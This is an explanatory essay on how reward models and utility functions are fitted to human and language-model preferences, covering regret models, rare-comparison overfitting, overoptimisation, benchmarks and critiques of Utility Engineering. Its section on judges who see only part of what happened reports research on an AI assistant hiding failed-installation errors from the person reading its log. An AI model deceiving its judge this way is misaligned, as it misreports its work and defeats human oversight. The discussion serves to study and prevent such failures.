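Knox and colleagues proved that if people judge clips by regret, unlimited comparisons of every possible pair identify the reward function well enough to determine which policies are best. They also gave three cases in which comparisons based on summed reward don't identify the reward function that well.

In one example, a safe action earns 0, while a risky one wins some amount or loses 10 with equal probability. Someone who always prefers the clip with more reward ranks the win above the safe action and the safe action above the loss. Her ranking is the same whether the win is worth 9, which makes the risky action worse than the safe one on average, or 11, which makes it better. If her judgements were noisy, an analyst could tell the two cases apart by how often she preferred each clip. Someone judging by regret would rank even an unlucky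 gamble above the safe action when the win is worth 11.

The next case is more serious in practice. Adding the same amount to the reward for every step doesn't change any comparison between clips of equal length. But if the van loses 1 per step and the fitted reward is higher by 2, the van gains 1 per step under the fitted reward and does best by never arriving. Knox and colleagues found that this ambiguity severely harmed learning in their experiments with the summed-reward model. In the last case, the discount factor, which is how much the person values future rewards, can't be inferred from comparing the summed rewards of single-step clips because those clips contain no later rewards to discount.

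Identifiability is an advantage only if people judge by regret. If the rewards are free parameters, preferences can't be evidence for regret over summed reward, because regret is itself a sum of the amounts by which each action falls short of the best one. An analyst can set each action's reward to minus its shortfall, and the summed-reward model will then predict the same judgements as the regret model. Maximising those rewards would produce the right behaviour in the same environment, provided the analyst doesn't also add a constant to them. It could fail if the destination moved, since the rewards would still be higher for steps towards the old one.

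Bootstrapped returns create a similar ambiguity. If both clips in every pair start from the same place, the analyst can lower the expected future reward at some location, raise the reward for arriving there and lower the reward for leaving it by the same amount, without changing any comparison. Clips that start in different places help to distinguish expected future reward from immediate reward.

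### Evidence from human judgements

Knox and colleagues avoided the problem of free reward parameters by teaching participants the rewards first. People learned to drive a delivery van around a grid, where each step cost money, the destination paid $50 and hitting a sheep lost $50. They then judged pairs of clips. After excluding participants who understood the task poorly, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. They adjusted only the scale of the rewards in each model.

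On held-out judgements, the average loss was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for the summed-reward model and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50% for the choices people actually made. Neither model predicts individual judgements well, but the difference between them is large across the whole data set.

A separate result is stronger evidence against summed reward. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people tended to prefer the clip in which the van's prospects improved more (a rank correlation of at least 0.3). If only the sum mattered, the van's prospects should have made no difference, whatever the formula for noise. This result supports regret over summed reward, but it does not show that people subtract the value of the starting position exactly as the regret formula requires. The exclusions may also have helped the regret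 model, which assumes that people recognise good driving.

The practical advantage was smaller. With 181 or more of these preferences, both models led to near-optimal driving. With about 18 to 90, the regret model did so more often. The researchers had collected some of the data specifically to help the summed-reward model, which did worse than random driving without that data.

Marklund and Van Roy object that the regret model assumes that people have correct beliefs. Suppose someone prefers a clip in which a robot goes left because she wrongly thinks that a robot leaving the left side of the grid will reappear on the right, next to a treasure. An analyst who assumes that she knows the layout and judges by regret will conclude that she likes the left side. The bootstrapped model can instead attribute her choice to a high expectation of what comes next. Marklund and Van Roy prove that if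 a person's judgements of clips follow from a consistent picture of the future, even a false one, then whenever a reward function and a set of expectations together fit all those judgements, the reward function ranks complete futures as the person does. The proof requires preferences between clips of every length and assumes that no clip has permanent effects in that picture of the future. The bootstrapped model also covers people who only sum rewards, since their expectations can be zero everywhere.

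### Judges who see only part of what happened

Mistaken beliefs become more dangerous when the agent can influence what the judge sees. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of an AI assistant that installs software while a person reads its log. If an installation fails, the assistant can hide the error messages.

Suppose a visible failure is worth −5 to the person, a hidden failure −6, and not attempting the installation 0. When the log shows nothing, she thinks there is a 10% chance that the assistant hid a failure and a 90% chance that it never tried. Such a log therefore has an expected value of −0.6, so she prefers it to one that shows an error. A reward model trained on her judgements will score hidden failures higher than visible ones, and it will predict her future judgements perfectly.

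Lang and colleagues proved that this type of problem is unavoidable in a certain sense. If what happens fully determines what the judge sees, and training finds a policy that looks best to the judge but isn't, then that policy earns less than a truly best policy that doesn't look best, but appears to earn more. The judge's overestimates minus her underestimates must therefore be larger on average for the trained policy. Either she overestimates it more, which the researchers call *deceptive inflation*, or she underestimates it less, which they call *overjustification*. An example of overjustification is an assistant that fills the log with unwanted detail to prove that an installation worked.

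Knowing exactly what the judge sees and believes helps, but may not be enough to determine the rewards. If a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant had switched off error messages, the judge's judgements depend only on the average value of the two cases, so an analyst can raise one value and lower the other without changing any prediction. In four simulated tests, a method that used the judge's true beliefs found the best policy three times, while the standard method never did. The researchers attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the data did not determine the rewards.

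### When a pair appears only once

Even if the Bradley-Terry formula is exactly right and the judges see everything, a finite data set can produce very wrong scores. In 2022, developers of an early RLHF system reported that their reward model's loss on test data could rise after a single pass through the training data. In *Iterative Data Smoothing*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) traced such failures to comparisons that appear rarely.

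Suppose the true rewards are 1 for curry and 0 for both soup and salad. The data include 1,000 comparisons of curry with soup but only one of curry with salad. The employee has a 27% chance of choosing the salad in that one comparison. If she does, every increase in salad's score makes her choice more probable under the model, so maximum likelihood pushes the gap between salad and curry towards infinity.

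| Fitted gap, salad over curry | Loss on the one recorded choice | Expected loss on new choices between them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.313 | 1.04 |
| 3 | 0.049 | 2.24 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 3.66 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 7.31 |

The lowest expected loss in the last column is 0.58, at the true gap of −1. If she takes the curry instead, the fitted gap goes to infinity in the other direction, which is also wrong but ranks the better dish first.

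Zhu and colleagues proved that for any number of comparisons above 500, there is a three-option problem in which the fitted model's expected loss has at least a 0.09 probability of exceeding the true model's by an arbitrarily large amount. In their example, each of the n comparisons has a 1 in n chance of involving one rare pair, so that pair appears exactly once in about 37% of data sets. When it does, that comparison favors the worse option 27% of the time, so the probability of both is 0.37 × 0.27, or about 0.10. The theorem is consistent with the standard result that maximum likelihood finds the true rewards with unlimited data, because the rare pair in this example becomes rarer as the data set grows.

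Stopping training early helps because, if all scores start equal, the first step moves each score in proportion to the option's wins minus its losses. Curry, with about 731 wins and 269 losses against soup, therefore moves far ahead of salad, which has a single win.

Their remedy, *iterative data smoothing*, updates the scores on each pass through the data and then replaces every label with a weighted average of the old label and the model's current prediction. Frequent comparisons change the scores before their labels have moved much, while the labels of rare comparisons drift towards 50% first, so the scores hardly move. Zhu and colleagues proved that, for suitable settings, the predictions for frequently compared pairs approach the observed frequencies. The same theorem implies that the developer has to stop in time, because the idealised process comes to rest only when every pair has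 equal scores.

In their experiments with reward models of up to 3 billion parameters, ordinary training began to overfit after one or two passes, while the smoothed version kept improving. They took the true preferences from a larger reward model, so the data followed the Bradley-Terry formula by design. The results therefore support smoothing as a remedy for sampling noise, but they don't show how well it would work when people's preferences break the formula. The researchers acknowledge that such systematic errors may also contribute to the problem.

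### Overoptimisation as a test

A reward model's errors matter more once developers train a policy to score highly on it. *Overoptimisation* occurs when further training raises the scores but makes the behaviour worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton reported in 2022 that the true reward first rises and then falls as the policy moves away from its starting point.

Suppose an assistant orders the employee's lunch and begins by choosing curry on 30% of days, soup on 69% and salad on 1%. After the unlucky comparison above, training stopped when the scores were 1 for curry, 0 for soup and 3 for salad. If the developer penalises the assistant for departing from its starting policy, its best policy is proportional to

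starting probability × e^(λ × score)

where a larger λ means a weaker penalty. The true reward is 1 for curry and 0 for the others.

| λ | Salad ordered | Average score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 4% | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 12% | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 58% | 2.06 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 99% | 2.98 | 0.01 |

Ordinary held-out data would not have exposed the error, because nearly all the comparisons are between curry and soup, and the model predicts those as well as any model can. But the trained policy chooses whatever has the highest score, including options that score high only by mistake.

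The developer can therefore test the reward model by training the policy, then asking the employee to compare the new lunches with the old ones. At λ = 4, the reward model predicts that she will prefer the new lunch about 93% of the time, but she will prefer it about 43% of the time. This refutes the fitted scores but not the Bradley-Terry formula, since scores of 1, 0 and 0 would fit all her choices. The test also depends on what the judge can see. If the assistant has learned to hide failed installations, a judge who reads more logs will still agree with the reward model's mistake.

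### Benchmarks and downstream results

Researchers usually compare reward models on benchmarks that measure how often a model gives the better answer the higher score. The result depends on the test data as well as the model. Pukdee and colleagues trained the same kind of reward model on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public data sets and tested all of them on one, UltraFeedback. *Connectivity* here measures how well the training comparisons distinguish between scoring rules that disagree about the test answers.

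| Training data | Average gap between scores | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

The two safety data sets had large gaps between scores but low connectivity, and they had the two lowest accuracies. Four data sets are too few to establish a general rule, and accuracy didn't follow connectivity exactly, since PKU-SafeRLHF had the lowest connectivity but not the lowest accuracy. The test labels also came from a Skywork reward model, which gives each answer one score and so can't produce cycles. This benchmark therefore could not have penalised a reward model for assuming that there are no cycles.

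High accuracy doesn't guarantee a good policy either. Accuracy depends only on which answer has the higher score, while training also depends on the size of the gap. Multiplying every score in the lunch example by 4 would leave the benchmark result unchanged, but at λ = 1 the average true reward would fall from 0.48 to 0.01. Larger gaps can also help. Pukdee and colleagues cite 2025 findings that a language model learns better from rewards that vary more.

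*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* reports both kinds of result for its hybrid model. With a small language model, Gemma-2B-it, accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench 2 improved by 1.23% over the alternatives. The hybrid model did especially well on questions with several equally good answers, but handling ties better is not evidence that people's preferences are cyclic. A chatbot trained with the hybrid model won 44.75% of its comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, after an adjustment for answer length, and beat chatbots trained with the Bradley-Terry and General Preference models. But the researchers combined the hybrid model with a new training method, while the other chatbots used an older one. To measure the preference model's contribution, they would need to train a chatbot with each preference model by the same method.

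## Utility functions fitted to language models' choices

A chatbot trained with a reward model might also have preferences of its own. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, found that language models' choices between outcomes fit a utility function, and that the fit is better for more capable models. They concluded that value systems have emerged in these models. Their data are good evidence that the choices are consistent, but much weaker evidence that a utility function causes the choices.

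### Five hundred outcomes, two at a time

The researchers collected 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, global poverty falling by 10% and an asteroid devastating the Earth. They gave each of 23 language models two outcomes at a time, labelled A and B, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to reply with one letter. They typically asked each question ten times, and also asked it with the order of the outcomes reversed.

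They then fitted a *Thurstonian* model, which gives each outcome a mean utility μ and a variance σ². The language model chooses as if it drew a utility for each outcome from a bell curve and took the higher one:

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which is S-shaped like the logistic function. An outcome has a large variance when the answers about it are erratic.

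More capable language models, as measured by the general-knowledge test MMLU, were more decisive. Their choices were also less likely to form cycles, and in the largest models the probability of a cycle was below 1%. Fitted utilities predicted more of their held-out choices as well.

### Answers that would refute the fit

Ten outcomes have ten means and ten variances, but two of these 20 parameters only set the zero point and the units. The model therefore has 18 free parameters to fit 45 probabilities, one for each pair of outcomes, so it places at least 27 restrictions on those probabilities. With 500 outcomes, it has 998 free parameters for 124,750 pairs.

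The variances make this model less restrictive than Bradley-Terry, but it still requires that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A beats C with a probability above the lower of those two. Given the canteen employee's two figures of 73.1%, the model would allow any higher figure for curry over salad, as a model with a free penalty term would, but her 60% would still refute it.

Held-out accuracy is a less strict test because Mazeika and colleagues counted only which outcome in each pair won more often, so it tests the ranking and not the probabilities. The test could still have failed. If a language model's answers to different pairs had been unrelated, the utilities would have predicted only about half of the held-out choices.

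The trend in cycles is harder to interpret. Cycles could become rarer simply because larger models answer less noisily, even if smaller ones already had a ranking. A model that follows a fixed ranking in 95% of its answers will form cycles in 4.75% of triples, while one that follows it in 99% will form them in about 1%. Many of the outcomes are also so different, like the kayak and the asteroid, that cycles among them would be surprising.

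A utility function can predict all of a language model's choices even if those choices don't reflect the model's values. For example, if a model always chose the shorter description, its choices would never form a cycle, and a utility function would predict all of them.

### From utilities to exchange rates

The researchers also calculated how many lives in one country GPT-4o treated as equal to one life in another. For each country they fitted the curve

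U(N lives saved) = a ln N + b

and found the numbers of lives at which two countries' curves were equal. They reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

If two countries have the same slope a and their values of b differ by g, the exchange rate is e^(g/a). The rate therefore depends on how strongly the answers respond to the number of lives, as well as on nationality. The table shows three ways to get a rate of ten, assuming every outcome has a variance of 1.

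| Slope a | Gap g | One Japanese life chosen over one American life | Ten American lives chosen over one American life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.30 | 95% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 79% | 79% |
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 56% | 56% |

In the last row, the language model only slightly favours Japanese lives. The exchange rate is still ten because the model's choices hardly depend on the number of lives.

The researchers excluded any group whose utilities fitted the curve poorly, and any language model whose choices between money now and money later gave no consistent discount curve. Excluding these cases is sensible if the aim is to measure a rate, but they are the evidence against describing the choices with such curves.

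### Order, ties and refusals

When Mazeika and colleagues offered GPT-4o a choice between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever was listed first. It chose $10,000 over the car, and the car over $1,000, in both orders. The researchers interpret "always A" as a way of expressing indifference when the prompt doesn't allow it, so they average over the two orders, which turns "always A" into a 50–50 split. Averaging made the utilities considerably better at predicting held-out choices.

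But this improvement doesn't show that the language model is indifferent. A language model that valued the car at $5,000 and had a constant bias towards the first option, worth $3,000, would give the same six answers, although it prefers the car to $3,000. Averaging would also remove much of the effect of such a bias. As with annotators who favour the first answer they read, averaging before the fit means that order effects can no longer count as evidence against the utility function.

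Refusals raise a similar problem, since the Thurstonian model allows only two answers. Suppose a language model answers A six times, never answers B and refuses 14 times. A wins 100% of the time if the analyst drops the refusals, and 65% if the analyst counts them as ties. According to the first author, the team asked about saving people from terminal illness partly to avoid refusals. Avoiding refusals makes the data easier to fit, but a refusal may be evidence that the language model does not rank the outcomes.

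### Rewording the questions

The researchers tested whether superficial changes to the questions affected the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased them, relabelled the options and placed them after long software-engineering logs. The utilities stayed highly correlated, which is good evidence that the answers aren't arbitrary. But a correlation across many different outcomes can stay high even if the small differences that determine an exchange rate change a great deal.

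One critic reran the exchange-rate experiment with the published code and got 6.2 American lives per Japanese life. When the critic reworded each option to state both who would be saved and who would die, the rate fell to 1.7. The rate for Christian and atheist lives fell from 5.9 to 1.4, although the order of the groups stayed the same. The rates would fall if GPT-4o became either less sensitive to nationality and religion or more sensitive to the number of lives, and these figures don't show which happened.

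Mazeika, the first author, replied that the original questions asked how good each piece of news would be, without implying that choosing one outcome would prevent the other. On this view, the new wording describes different states of the world, so different utilities are unsurprising. Mazeika agreed that the paper should have been clearer about this, and that language models do not have a single utility function. In a comment quoted in *Frontier LLM Race Sex Exchange Rates*, he added that letting models reason before answering brings the exchange rates much closer to 1, and compared the values found without and with reasoning to fast and slow thinking.

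These replies are reasonable, but they weaken the original claim. If each wording and each amount of reasoning can have its own utility function, answers that change between them can never refute the theory. Economists face the same problem when they re-estimate the noise for every game.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested how format affects language models' answers to survey questions. They gave five leading models 180 questions, reversed the order of the response options, and varied whether the models replied with a number or the text of an option. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted the answers by more than 0.114, which is one standard deviation of the differences between countries in human answers.

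Another test of whose lives GPT-4o values more covered 11 countries and used two rating scales. GPT-4o favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no neutral option, but chose "no preference" for every pair on a five-point scale.

This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that averaging over both orders captures indifference. Khan and colleagues also averaged over both orders, so an indifferent model should have scored every country equally on the four-point scale. GPT-4o may have weak leanings that fall below an indifference threshold when a neutral answer is available. Alternatively, its developers may have trained it to say that all lives are equal. Mazeika and colleagues had noted that it may deny such preferences when asked directly. Khan and colleagues did not fit utilities or exchange rates, so their experiment is not an exact replication.

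An analyst could test the threshold explanation by varying the number of people saved. If GPT-4o still answered neutrally when choosing between saving one person in one country and 1,000 in another, its answers would look more like a refusal to compare lives than a sign that it valued the two options almost equally.

### Budgets and identical portfolios

Other researchers have applied economists' tests of consistent spending to language models. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Chen and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to divide budgets between two goods in decisions about risk, time, food and other people. GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997 on Afriat's efficiency index in all four areas, higher than people score in comparable experiments.

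This test was not very demanding, because it used only two goods and a limited number of budgets. A simple rule can also produce a perfect score, as it did for the employee who always ticked the first box. A language model that always spent half the budget on each good would satisfy the axiom at any prices, because those purchases maximise the product of the two quantities.

The results also depend on the prompt. According to *Revealed Rationality*, Wen found in 2025 that telling a language model to act as an economist or a biotechnology expert made its purchases substantially less consistent. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that results also vary with the model, its version and the subject, and that a prompt is only an analogue of a real budget.

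*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tests six consistency conditions on choices between investment portfolios. The language models were coherent about the economic content, such as risk and return, but often failed *reflexivity*, which requires treating two identical portfolios as equally good. Changing the labels or positions changed the weight a model gave to each copy.

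No utility function over portfolios can explain this, since both copies have the same utility. The analyst can account for it by adding a bonus for a label or position, but the explanation remains testable only if the bonus must be the same in every comparison.

### Fitting a model of polite speech

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-Offs in Language Models*, took a model that psychologists had developed to explain people's choices and fitted it to language models. A speaker has tasted a friend's cake and privately rates it from one to five stars. The language model picks what the speaker would say from eight phrases, such as "amazing" or "not amazing". The cognitive model scores each phrase by a weighted sum of three utilities:

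- *Informational*: the logarithm of the probability that the listener infers the true rating.
- *Social*: the number of stars the listener will infer, on average.
- *Presentational*: how well the phrase conveys the balance of honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project.

The free parameters are the three weights, the projected balance φ (1 for pure honesty, 0 for pure kindness), and α, which sets how strongly the scores affect the choice.

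Suppose the cake deserves one star. After hearing "terrible", the listener assigns an 80% probability to one star and expects 1.2 stars on average. After "not amazing", the probability is 30% and the average is 2.2 stars. Without presentational utility, a speaker with α = 4 and weights of 0.7 on information and 0.3 on kindness says "terrible" 82% of the time when choosing between these two phrases. Swapping the weights reduces this to 16%.

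This model would be easy to refute if it were wrong, because it has at most five free parameters with which to fit 35 independent probabilities, covering eight phrases at each of five ratings. The researchers estimated the literal meanings of the phrases from separate yes-or-no questions, so they could not adjust those meanings to fit the choices.

On held-out data, the mean squared error was 0.03 with the fitted parameters and 0.06 with parameters drawn at random. This shows that the fitted values carry over to new answers, but not that the politeness model is right, because both errors come from that model. If the errors are in choice probabilities, 0.03 means a typical error of about 17 percentage points, which is large when there are eight phrases to choose from. A comparison with a rival model, such as one that picks the phrase closest to the true rating, would be more informative.

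Changing the instructions provides better evidence. φ and the weight on information rose when Murthy and colleagues told language models to be informative, and fell when they told the models to make the listener feel good. These shifts were larger than in people given similar goals. The parameters therefore reflect something real about the answers, but they describe a language model under a particular prompt rather than a fixed set of values.

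The researchers acknowledge that the parameters of such a complex model may be hard to infer reliably, and that these three goals may not best describe language models. Parameter recovery could address only the first problem.

### Do preferred outcomes motivate better work?

If a language model acts on a utility function, it should try harder when success leads to an outcome it prefers. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven language models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. They first repeated the forced-choice procedure with religions, animal species, countries and policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average.

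They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. In one version the outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three other language models judged which text was better without seeing the promised outcome.

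| Comparison | First version judged better | Significant results, out of 28 |
|---|---|---|
| High-utility or low-utility outcome | 51.2% | 0 |
| Plea for effort or no plea | 76.8% | 25 |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 10 |

The 95% confidence interval for the first row runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so any effect of the preferred outcome was small. The second row shows that the models could write better and that the judges could tell. According to *Do LLMs Have Desires*, a post about the same experiments, the researchers had first tried standard tests of science, mathematics and coding, but pleading for effort didn't raise the scores. Finding no effect of the preferred outcome on those tests would therefore have meant little.

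The experiment still relies on the auxiliary assumption that the language models treated the sponsor's promise as real. Another comparison suggests that they did not ignore it. When the sponsor promised to fund something harmful, the model's text won only 40.5% of the time against one written with no sponsor. This may reflect training, since Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid. It could also mean that only very bad outcomes affect the quality of the work. In either case, the difference between high and low utility in the questionnaire did not predict how well the models wrote.

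Mazeika and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that the utilities guide decisions. For the first, they asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, and the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility over 60% of the time. But these answers, like the choices used to fit the utilities, are opinions about hypothetical outcomes. A language model that had learned which paintings people admire would give similar answers in both cases.

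A simple linear formula could also predict the utilities from the models' internal activity, more accurately in larger models. This shows that the information is present, but not that the models use it. Researchers could test whether they do by altering the activity and checking whether the choices change as expected from the utilities.

Even if a language model computes a score for each outcome and uses it to answer the questionnaire, it may not use the score when it writes an essay. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) describes one way to look for such gaps, which is to estimate preferences from ten established choice tests and five new ones, then check whether they match the preferences inferred from strategic interactions. According to Zhou and Ackerman's summary, Slama and colleagues (2026) found that language models' preferences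 predicted which charities they recommended and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. We would expect this if the score matters mainly when someone asks the model for a judgement.
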